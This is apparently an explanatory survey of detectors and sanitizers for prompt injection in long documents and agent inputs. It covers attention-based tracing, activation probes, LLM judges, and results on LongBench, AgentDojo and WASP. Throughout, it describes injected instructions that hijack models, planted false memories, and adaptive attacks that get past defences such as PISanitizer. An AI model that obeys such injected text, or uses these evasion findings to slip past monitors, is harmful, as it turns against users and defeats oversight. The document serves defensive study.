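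Two other removal methods in the same experiments, DataFilter and PromptArmor, avoid the long search. DataFilter is a model trained to copy out a text without its injected instructions. PromptArmor uses a large language model to find and delete them, and Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o. The table compares the three methods, with the ASR averaged over all six LongBench tasks.

| Removal method | Wikipedia task, no attack | ASR, Combined attack | Seconds per clean input |
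|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.74 | 9.6 |
| PromptLocate | 0.27 | 0.01 | 761.2 |
| DataFilter | 0.33 | 0.21 | 15.9 |
| PromptArmor | 1.00 | 0.56 | 10.8 |

DataFilter was fast but damaged clean documents almost as much as PromptLocate did. It is designed mainly for short inputs to agents. PromptArmor did no measurable harm to clean documents, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. GPT-4o can read all of these texts at once, so a small inspection window can't explain its misses.

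## Detection from the model's attention and activations

The scanners in the previous section judge a document by its text or by what a model writes in response to it. Newer methods use the numbers a language model computes while it processes the text. If an injected instruction changes what the model is about to do, some of these numbers should change too, even when the instruction is only 30 of 20,000 tokens.

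### Attention weights and activations

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a vector, usually of thousands of numbers. The vector depends on the token and the text before it. Researchers call these vectors *activations*.

Each layer also has several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it. These *attention weights* add up to 1, and a token with a higher weight has more influence on the head's output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token.

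The attention weights at the last token of the prompt matter most for detection, because the model generates the first word of its answer from there. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 10,000-token paper would give each token a weight of 0.0001. A sentence that determines the answer usually gets far more than that in at least some heads.

Only someone who runs the model can read its attention weights and activations, so customers of a closed model have to use those of a separate, open model.

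### Attention Tracker

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed that some attention heads normally give a lot of weight to the user's instruction, but shift it to the injected instruction during an attack. They call this shift the "distraction effect" and use it to detect attacks.

Their method first has to find the heads that show the effect. The researchers took 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, made a second copy of each with a simple injection, and measured how much attention each head gave to the user's instruction. They kept a head if

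μ_clean − kσ_clean > μ_attack + kσ_attack

where μ is the head's average, σ is the standard deviation and k is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 on clean texts and 0.30 on contaminated ones, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. Then 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52 is greater than 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, so the head qualifies.

For a new document, Attention Tracker averages the selected heads' attention to the user's instruction. It flags the document if this average, the *focus score*, is below a threshold. The check adds almost no computation, since the model computes the attention weights anyway.

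Hung and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random contaminated text as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5. On two collections of short texts, Attention Tracker improved on existing detectors by up to 10 per cent. The researchers also reported that the selected heads worked on other datasets without further training.

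### Focus scores in long documents

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code calculates the score differently from the original paper. For each head, it uses

focus score = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the total attention to the user's instruction and A(D) is the total attention to the document. A longer document has more tokens that can attract attention, so it can lower the score without containing an injection.

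Suppose the user's instruction gets ten times as much attention as 200 tokens of ordinary text, and an injection diverts half of the instruction's share to the document. The focus scores are then:

| Document | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 10 / 11 = 0.91 | 5 / 11 = 0.45 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 / 60 = 0.17 | 5 / 60 = 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.6 works well for the short document but flags the long one whether or not it is contaminated. No single threshold works for both lengths, because the clean long document scores lower than the contaminated short one.

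Real attention heads are less regular than this, but the test results are consistent with it. In the PISanitizer experiments, Geng and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged every clean document in all six LongBench datasets. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues found that it lowered the model's average score on clean texts from 0.74 to 0.15 across 13 datasets.

The score also fell from 1.00 to 0.61 on short SQuAD paragraphs, so length isn't the only cause. Kawasaki and Lee found a bug in the original code that, for some models, misplaced the boundary between the instruction and the document. Both teams used open-source implementations of existing defences, so the bug may have caused some of their false alarms.

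Kawasaki and Lee corrected the bug and tested the method on 51 samples from AgentDojo, in which agents retrieve data with tools. For most model families, detection was still close to chance, which they attribute to the long, structured tool outputs. Their version, AttnDA, uses all heads and gives more weight to those that best separate clean from contaminated examples. It improved detection on several agent benchmarks but still performed poorly on AgentDojo when trained on other data. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from the application itself, whereas Attention Tracker was meant to work without them.

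### PIShield

*PIShield* (2025) describes a scanner of the same name that uses activations instead of attention weights. The scanner computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's activation at particular layers, using learned weights, and classifies the text as contaminated or not based on the sum. Researchers call this kind of small classifier a *probe*. Probing the last token makes sense because only its activation can draw on the whole text.

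PIShield needs labelled examples for training, and its developers warn that it may flag harmless instructions. When Liu and colleagues tested it alongside Attention Tracker in LongPIBench, PIShield instead missed malicious instructions. Each cell in the table below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Documents | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, real | PIShield, synthetic | PIShield, real |
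|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.43 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.42 |
| Résumés | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.45 | 0.00 / 0.74 |
| Emails | 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.67 |
| Code | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.18 |

Attention Tracker caught most attacks but flagged between a sixth and a half of the clean documents. It did better in this test than on LongBench, where the texts were about as long. Different detection thresholds could explain the gap, but neither paper reports the one it used.

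PIShield raised no false alarms, but it missed between 13 and 85 per cent of the attacks in synthetic documents. It still did better on papers, emails and code than the first Prompt Guard, the best of the other seven scanners. Three of PIShield's developers also worked on LongPIBench, so the test wasn't independent, but they had no obvious reason to understate their own scanner's performance.

The detector raised no false alarms on 400 clean synthetic documents, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. The result also suggests that the threshold was stricter than necessary. A lower one might catch more attacks while raising a few false alarms, but Liu and colleagues report results for only one setting.

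### Averaging the scores or taking the highest

A probe can also score every token, not just the last one. It then has to combine thousands of scores into one, and a way of combining them that works on an email may not work on a research paper.

Suppose a probe gives 10 points to each of the 30 tokens in an injected instruction and none to any other token. It flags a text if the average is above 0.5. In a 300-token email, the average is 30 × 10 / 300 = 1, so the probe flags the email. In a 20,000-token document, the average is

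30 × 10 / 20,000 = 0.015

and the same instruction gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch it, but real probes don't give every harmless token exactly zero. A clean paper with an average of 0.02 would then trigger an alarm.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, because the maximum is 10 in both texts. However, every harmless token is now another chance of a false alarm, as every segment was for scanners that read 512 tokens at a time. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm in a clean text of n tokens is

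1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This is 0.3 per cent for 300 tokens and 18 per cent for 20,000. For 900,000 tokens it is 99.99 per cent.

A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of, for example, ten tokens and take the highest average. One stray token with a score of 10 raises the average of its stretch only to 1, while ten tokens of an injected instruction, each with that score, raise it to 10. A threshold of 5 separates the stray token from the instruction in a document of any length, unless several stray tokens are close together.

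### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on very long inputs. Its probes detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, not instructions injected by an outsider, so the error rates don't show how well such probes would find injections. The comparison is still relevant because both tasks require finding a short passage in a long text.

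Researchers at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes only on short inputs, using activations from a middle layer of the model. For the long tests, they combined requests with whole code repositories. The clean inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines scores | Clean long inputs flagged | Attacks in long inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% |
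| Average with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Maximum, three versions | 7.76 to 82.14% | 0.0 to 0.4% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The plain-average probe missed 13.69 per cent of attacks in short inputs and nearly all of them in long ones. The three maximum-based probes missed almost no attacks but raised many false alarms. The probe in the last row, which the researchers chose for further experiments, also uses learned weights within each ten-token stretch.

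How a probe is trained also affects its accuracy. A probe trained with ten-token averages but tested with a maximum had error rates of 1.85 and 1.73 per cent. Training the probe with learned weights on long inputs reduced the share of attacks it missed from 87.88 to 1.34 per cent, but its false positive rate rose from 0.0 to 1.17 per cent and training cost 22 times as much.

A false positive rate of 1.23 per cent is very low for texts of this length. To match it, a scanner that splits 900,000 tokens into 512-token segments could wrongly flag at most about one clean segment in 140,000, assuming its false alarms were independent. The clean inputs were all code, though, and a mixed collection of documents might cause more false alarms.

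The selected probe missed 42.46 per cent of short attacks that a language model had disguised, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against adaptive attacks. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a large language model used as the classifier, so it can serve as a first check. When the researchers passed the 8 per cent of inputs for which the probe's result was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work in Gemini.

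### How PISanitizer finds an instruction

PISanitizer also scores each token, but it uses attention weights and deletes the suspicious passage instead of blocking the document. It runs on a helper model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which processes the document before the user's model does.

PISanitizer prompts a helper model to follow any instruction it finds in the document, whereas most defences try to stop a model from doing so. If the document contains an injected instruction, the helper's attention should concentrate on it. The helper generates only one token, which the system discards, so following the instruction does no harm.

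Let a(k, l, h) be the attention weight from the generated token to token k of the document, in head h of layer l. PISanitizer then works in five steps:

1. It averages the weights over the H heads of each layer: s(k, l) = (1/H) Σₕ a(k, l, h).
2. It takes the highest of these averages over all layers: s(k) = maxₗ s(k, l).
3. It smooths the scores over nine neighbouring tokens, or five in documents under 500 tokens, and finds the peaks. It ignores peaks below 0.005.
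4. It combines peaks less than ten tokens apart into a group, together with the tokens around them.
5. It finds the group with the highest s(k) and deletes it if this score is above a threshold, θ = 0.01.

It repeats the process up to five times, in case the document contains several injections, and stops as soon as there is nothing to delete.

Suppose the helper has only two layers with two heads each, and the document is the staff handbook with the hidden request for a pancake recipe. The table shows the attention weights for three of the document's tokens.

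| Token | Layer 1 | Average | Layer 2 | Average | s(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | 0.002, 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001, 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| pancake | 0.001, 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.030, 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| recipe | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.020, 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

"Pancake" and "recipe" are next to each other, so they are in the same group. The group's highest score is 0.040, which is above the threshold, so PISanitizer deletes the group. If no other token scores above 0.005 in the second round, the process ends.

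The second step uses the maximum because only some layers respond to the injection. If the helper had 32 layers and "pancake" scored 0.040 in one of them and 0.002 in the others, its average would be 0.0032, almost the same as the score for "holiday". Averaging made less difference in practice. On questions across several documents, averaging over all heads and layers left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.01 but lowered the score on clean texts from 0.59 to 0.55.

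The instruction to the helper matters more. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with the user's own question, the helper's attention went to the passages that contained the answer. PISanitizer deleted some of those passages, and the clean score fell to 0.42. When the helper had no instruction, the success rate of the simplest attack rose from 0.04 to 0.10.

### PISanitizer on LongBench

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on the six LongBench tasks with five hand-written attacks and one automated search. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 27 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. With PISanitizer, they succeeded in at most 4 per cent. The researchers also put PISanitizer in front of six other models, including GPT-5, and the Combined attack succeeded in at most 2 per cent of cases.

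On average, PISanitizer deleted 90 per cent of the injected tokens (recall), and 80 per cent of the tokens it deleted belonged to the injection (precision). These are rates for tokens, not documents. The remaining parts of an instruction were usually too incomplete to work.

PISanitizer removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents, and the model's scores on them stayed the same to two decimal places on all six tasks. Under attack, it did worst on code completion, where the score was between 0.35 and 0.40 instead of 0.42. Losing a few clean tokens probably does more damage to a program than to a report.

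Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds on an H100 GPU. Judging from the total running times, clean inputs took about 0.6 seconds and contaminated ones 2 to 3, probably because they needed more than one round. Length had little effect within the tested range, and the attack success rate was 0.01 for texts of more than 8,000 words. The experiments don't show whether a fixed threshold would still work at hundreds of thousands of tokens, where the weights have to cover far more text.

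### Tests against adaptive attacks

Geng and colleagues argue that the more strongly an instruction compels a model to obey, the more attention the helper model gives it, and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. They tried six attacks tailored to the defence in question answering over several documents, and none had an attack success rate above 0.04.

PIArena's adaptive attack, which automatically revises the injected text in response to the defence, was far more successful. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against PISanitizer on the same six datasets, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the user's model.

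| LongBench task | Combined attack | Plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Code completion | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Matching a summary to a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

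The dilemma therefore doesn't hold for every attack. A text can evidently change the answer of the user's model without attracting enough of the helper's attention. One reason may be that the helper is prompted to follow instructions in the text, while the user's model is prompted to summarize it. PIArena did not measure attention, so this explanation is untested. The results for plain instructions also suggest that the dilemma doesn't always hold. Without a defence, they succeeded less often than the Combined attack on every task, but more of them got past PISanitizer.

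SecAlign++ resisted the adaptive attack better, with an attack success rate of 0.02 to 0.44 on these tasks, but it lowered performance on clean inputs more. It scored 0.22 on code completion, compared with 0.61 without a defence and 0.62 with PISanitizer.

The five people who wrote PIArena had all worked on PISanitizer too, so this was not an independent test, although they reported results that count heavily against their own defence. LongPIBench did not test PISanitizer, so that defence's performance against the authority attack is unknown.

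### False facts and harmless instructions

PISanitizer responds to instructions, so it offers little protection against false facts. When PIArena planted false information in retrieved texts, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate only from 0.81 to 0.67. It also failed on pages from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, where the attack success rate was 0.38 with PISanitizer and 0.37 without it.

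Detectors can also mistake an instruction that the user wants the model to follow for a malicious one. On AgentDojo without an attack, PISanitizer reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 82 to 71 per cent. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 tasks it affected depended on an instruction in the data, such as a bill with instructions to pay a particular account.

A fraudulent bill could use the same words as a genuine one, and the model's attention doesn't show which account is genuine. Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to flag such instructions, then having a person confirm the payment or checking it against security rules.

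## AgentWatcher: scanning only the text behind an action

PISanitizer deletes instructions without considering what the user asked for, so it can remove the payment details from a bill that the user wants an agent to pay. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) compares instructions with the user's request. It lets the agent propose its next action, traces which passages in the agent's input led to that action, and gives only those passages to a second model, the judge. The judge uses written rules to decide whether the passages contain an injected instruction. If they do, the system can stop the agent and warn the user.

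An action can be a tool call, a click or a finished answer, so the method also works for questions about a long document. Wang and colleagues expect a judge to be more accurate on a short excerpt than on the whole text.

### Tracing an action to its sources

A tracing model, by default Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the user's request, the document and the proposed action in one pass. Let a(i, j, l, h) be the attention weight from token j of the action to token i of the document, in head h of layer l. If the model has L layers with H heads each and the action has n tokens, the importance of token i is

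A(i) = (1 / LHn) Σ a(i, j, l, h)

with the sum running over all action tokens, layers and heads.

Single tokens are an unreliable guide, because some words of an injected instruction may get little attention. Models also concentrate attention on a few tokens, such as full stops, which collect information about the text around them. AgentWatcher therefore scores windows of ten tokens:

S(i) = (A(i) + A(i + 1) + … + A(i + 9)) / 10

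AgentWatcher takes the window with the highest score and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It then does the same with the next-best window whose expanded version doesn't overlap an earlier one, until it has three excerpts. The judge therefore reads at most 3 × 210 = 630 tokens of the document, or about 6 per cent of a 10,000-token paper. A 30-token instruction makes up about 5 per cent of these excerpts, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full paper.

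Suppose the windows have two words instead of ten, and the system adds one word before each window, none after it, and keeps two windows. An employee asks how many days of holiday staff can carry over, and the model's answer ends with a pancake recipe. The words in the handbook have these importance scores, in thousandths: staff 1, carry 2, five 6, days 4, parking 1, costs 1, add 2, pancake 9, recipe 7, sick 1, leave 1. The three best windows are:

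| Window | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pancake recipe | 8.0 | kept, with "add" before it |
| add pancake | 5.5 | skipped because it overlaps |
| five days | 5.0 | kept, with "carry" before it |

The judge reads "add pancake recipe" and "carry five days". The word "add" had a low score, but without it the judge would have no instruction to find.

AgentWatcher's windows can start at any token, so they are less likely than fixed segments to cut an instruction in two. The highest attack success rate (ASR) on LongBench was 0.18 across three tracing methods that use fixed segments, and 0.06 with AgentWatcher's windows.

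### The judge and its rules

The judge is a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the excerpts, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It outputs a short explanation, a verdict and a copy of any instruction it classifies as injected.

Ten general rules describe what counts as an injection, such as a request for secrets, an unrelated added request, a fake system message or text that takes control away from the user's task. For agents that use tools, further rules exempt instructions the agent needs for its task and anything from a source the user named. These exceptions can keep the system from flagging the genuine bill, but they also make it depend on the named source being trustworthy.

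Wang and colleagues trained the judge on 20,000 examples, half of them contaminated. They rewarded it for finding no injection in a clean text. On a contaminated text, the reward depended on how closely the passage it copied out matched the actual injection, so it received no reward for flagging the wrong passage. Training made little difference, since even the untrained model had an ASR of at most 0.07 on LongBench. Rules written by GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as the researchers' own, although with one set the agent completed 65 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, down from 71 per cent.

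Some cases remain ambiguous even with rules. In AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, a user asked an agent to buy a pencil set. The user's inbox also contained a genuine email from Alice, who wanted a light bulb bought through her account. The judge classified Alice's request as an injection because it was unrelated to the pencils and involved someone else's account and money. Wang and colleagues conclude that such requests can be impossible to classify without knowing whether the sender is trustworthy. On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded against AgentWatcher, and the agent completed 48.3 per cent of its tasks when there was no attack.

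### Results on LongBench and with agents

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on the six LongBench tasks, using PIArena's attacks and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the user's model. They compared it with two defences in which a language model reads the whole text, PromptArmor and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open model from OpenAI that classifies text according to a policy the developer writes. Wang and colleagues adapted its 20-billion-parameter version to detect injections. They also tested AgentWatcher's judge on the whole text instead of the excerpts.

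Each cell gives the ASR for a plain instruction, then for the Combined attack.

| LongBench task | No defence | PromptArmor | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | AgentWatcher's judge, whole text | AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.11 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.13 / 0.34 | 0.13 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
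| Summaries of government reports | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Code completion | 0.32 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Matching a summary to a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.11 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.55 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

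AgentWatcher stopped nearly every attack, and utility on clean texts stayed within 0.01 of the undefended score on all six tasks, so it can't have raised many false alarms. But it stops an attack by stopping the agent, which leaves the user without an answer. Since the judge copies out the injected instruction, a system could delete it and try again, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

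The next table gives the ASR on three benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo and InjecAgent each have two attacks.

| Benchmark | No defence | PromptArmor | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| InjecAgent | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| WASP | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the share of completed tasks from 73 to 71 per cent. With seven models tested as the agent, the ASR never exceeded 0.01 and utility never fell by more than four percentage points. Three of AgentWatcher's four developers had also worked on PIArena, so the LongBench test was not independent.

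The adaptive tests covered only code completion. Two automated searches, which used the responses of both the user's model and the judge as feedback, succeeded in 6 and 8 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 60 per cent without a defence. Four hand-written attacks on the judge succeeded in 3 to 9 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute these low rates to the delimiters that mark the untrusted text in the judge's prompt, but they did not test the judge without them. In LongPIBench, delimiters gave the user's model almost no protection, though they may work better for a judge whose only task is to look for injections. Wang and colleagues also warn that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

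### Length or the judge's ability?

When AgentWatcher's judge read the whole text, the average ASR for plain instructions fell from 0.39 to 0.06. When it read only the excerpts, the average fell to 0.03. For the Combined attack, both versions averaged less than 0.01. Most of the protection therefore came from the judge and its instructions, and shortening the text added little. However, the texts may have been as short as PIArena's, and excerpts could help more at 100,000 tokens.

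PromptArmor barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on the same texts, which is surprising given its developers' results. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four models as the judge. They measured the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on individual tool results. For their ASR, they counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks achieved it.

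| Judge | FPR | FNR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

GPT-4.1 followed injected instructions in more than half of cases as an agent, but as a judge it missed only about one in 770. A model can thus detect an instruction that it would otherwise follow. An adaptive search against this version of PromptArmor raised the attack success rate to only 0.34 per cent.

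The judge's accuracy depends on its size. Shi and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3 as the judge, with and without written reasoning. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63 per cent of clean inputs without reasoning; with reasoning, it missed 76 per cent of attacks. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 27 per cent of attacks without reasoning and 16 per cent with it. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way.

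The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model detects attacks. GPT-3.5 could not explain what prompt injection was and missed 60 per cent of the attacks. After Shi and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, it missed 16 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.06 to 11 per cent.

Wang and colleagues do not say which model PromptArmor used in their tests, so its poor results there could be due to a weak model. That can't explain the results in the PISanitizer paper, where PromptArmor used GPT-4o and still let through 56 per cent of attacks on LongBench. The same model missed less than 1 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, where tool results are usually much shorter. The difference in length may be the reason for the gap, but the attacks differed too.

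AgentWatcher's much smaller judge did well on whole texts, so length alone doesn't prevent detection. Unlike PromptArmor, it had detailed rules and could check the proposed action. For example, an answer that promotes a product nobody asked about is strong evidence that something in the document caused it. AgentWatcher also stops the agent when the judge finds an injection, while PromptArmor has to delete the right words. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

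### Detection in up to 50,000 tokens

*LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy* (Prudnikovas, 2025), a master's thesis at the National College of Ireland, directly varied the length of the text. Prudnikovas took 1,001 attack texts from an existing dataset and placed each in the middle of a news article. He asked five models whether the result contained an injection, putting the question either only before the text or both before and after it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the single question and then for the repeated one.

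| Added tokens | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 / 95 | 41 / 54 | 31 / 50 |
| 838 | 97 / 98 | 81 / 92 | 75 / 53 |
| 4,826 | 91 / 96 | 44 / 32 | 36 / 51 |
| 10,455 | 97 / 99 | 85 / 94 | 70 / 26 |
| 50,263 | 96 / 98 | not tested | 14 / 4 |

GPT-4.1 was at least as accurate with 50,000 added tokens as with none, while the smallest model missed most attacks. A larger model was not always accurate, since Llama 4 Maverick never exceeded 33 per cent at the lengths tested.

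These figures are close to recall, because only three of the 1,004 inputs were harmless. A model that flagged every input as suspicious would have scored 99.7 per cent, so the thesis can't show how many false alarms GPT-4.1 would raise.

Accuracy also didn't change steadily with length. Most models did much worse with the 4,826-token article than with the shorter one, and GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large recovered with the 10,455-token article. Prudnikovas used only one article per length, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the article itself, and something else about the 4,826-token article may have caused the dip. The improvement from no added text to 838 tokens may have a different cause, since an instruction on its own can look like an ordinary request but stands out in a news story.

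### WebSentinel: suspicious parts of a web page

WebSentinel also selects short passages for a judge, but it does so before the agent acts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, a different team from AgentWatcher's, designed it for web pages in two steps:

1. It collects the parts of the page where attackers are known to plant material, such as forms, comments, emails and pop-ups. Software finds most of them from patterns in the page's code, and GPT-4o finds the pop-ups, whose code varies too much.
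2. GPT-4o judges each part together with the rest of the page. It checks, for example, whether the part duplicates something already there, puts pressure on the reader or collects sensitive data without a good reason.

A fake login form may contain no instruction, but a second login form on a page that already has one is suspicious. The full page therefore provides evidence that is missing from an isolated segment.

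The test set had 3,698 contaminated pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages. WebSentinel missed 0 to 1.2 per cent of contaminated pages, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of clean pages, depending on the page type. PromptArmor, also with GPT-4o, missed 1.8 to 65.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 12.9 per cent.

Removing parts of the method shows what the judge needs. These rates are for the largest group of attacks and the matching clean pages.

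| What the judge receives | Contaminated pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each suspicious part, with the page | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Each suspicious part alone | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| The page, with no part singled out | 62.3% | 39.5% |

WebSentinel normally removes menus, scripts and other irrelevant code before the judge reads the page. Leaving them in made the text 11 times as long but raised the share of missed attacks only from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent. Extra text had little effect on detection as long as the judge was told which part to examine.

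The false positive rate averaged about 0.7 per cent across all clean pages. If the errors were independent, an agent that opened 50 clean pages would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

WebSentinel's list of suspicious parts comes from the same five attacks that Wang and colleagues used in the test. The results therefore don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar attack. An adaptive test changed the text of one type of attack but not its place on the page, and the miss rate rose from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent. The attack's success rate also fell from 64 to 6 per cent, because the text had to be less harmful to pass the checks.

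### The cost of a second reading

A judge that reads the whole document processes every token a second time. In the Irish thesis, the GPT-4.1 tests cost about €150 and contained roughly 133 million tokens of added text, which is about six cents per 50,000-token document. This is cheap for a single report but adds up for an agent that reads thousands of pages.

AgentWatcher doesn't avoid the second reading, because the tracing model has to process all the text to compute its attention weights. The computation for reading a text is roughly proportional to the model's parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For a document of 10,000 tokens, this product is, in trillions:

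| Judge | Judge reads everything | 8B model traces, judge reads 630 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40 | 83 |
| 32 billion parameters | 320 | 100 |

With AgentWatcher's default models, tracing takes about twice as much computation as giving the judge the whole document. Tracing saves computation only if the judge is considerably larger than the tracing model. An operator whose agent runs on an open model might be able to trace with the agent's own attention weights instead of a separate model.

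The estimate leaves out the time the judge needs to write its explanation. On AgentDojo, one AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on an A100 GPU, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the judge's reasoning. Checking every step of a 50-step task would add almost seven minutes. They recommend checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing passwords, and suggest tracing only the most recent material when the history is long. Both measures save time but leave some actions or text unchecked.

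### Attention is not the same as influence

AgentWatcher treats attention as a sign that a passage influenced the action. *Hidden in Memory* partly supports this. In every vulnerable model, successful injections received more attention than failed ones, with ratios of 1.6 and 1.8 in two of the models. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave the planted text noticeable attention and never followed it.

A harmless passage among the excerpts does little damage, because the judge still has to find an instruction in it. But if the tracing model misses the passage that mattered, the judge never receives it. This rarely happened in the LongBench tests, where excerpts worked at least as well as whole texts on almost every measure. However, PIArena's adaptive attack got past PISanitizer, which also relies on attention, in at least half the cases on every task. AgentWatcher's adaptive tests did not specifically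 target the tracing step.

For a closed model such as GPT-4o, the attention weights come from a different model, such as Llama, that reads the action afterwards. The weights show which passages Llama connects with the action, but these may not be the passages that led GPT-4o to produce it. Results were similar with three tracing models, so the choice of tracing model may not matter much in practice.

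### Instructions that take effect later

If an injected instruction in the agent's material doesn't influence the current action, AgentWatcher may not select it, and then the judge won't read it. This does no harm if the instruction never takes effect, but some attacks take effect later.

*Hidden in Memory* tested attacks in which a document plants a false memory about the user, which can affect a later conversation after the document is gone. Once the memory was in context, agents acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of tasks on a related subject, depending on the model. AgentWatcher could trace the memory to the document only at the moment the agent saved it, and it doesn't check then unless saving memories is on the list of risky actions. In the later conversation, the false memory looks like one of the user's own preferences.

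A scanner that reads every document on arrival doesn't have to wait for an action. The researchers tested several open models in this role on articles, legal filings, code and other documents, with an injection at a random sentence boundary. The scanner had to report whether the document contained injected instructions and give the first and last words of the passage, so that software could delete it. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the injection. In its main experiments, the study cut long documents to 16,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens. If it did the same for the scanner, the score is little evidence of how well the model would do on documents of 50,000 tokens.
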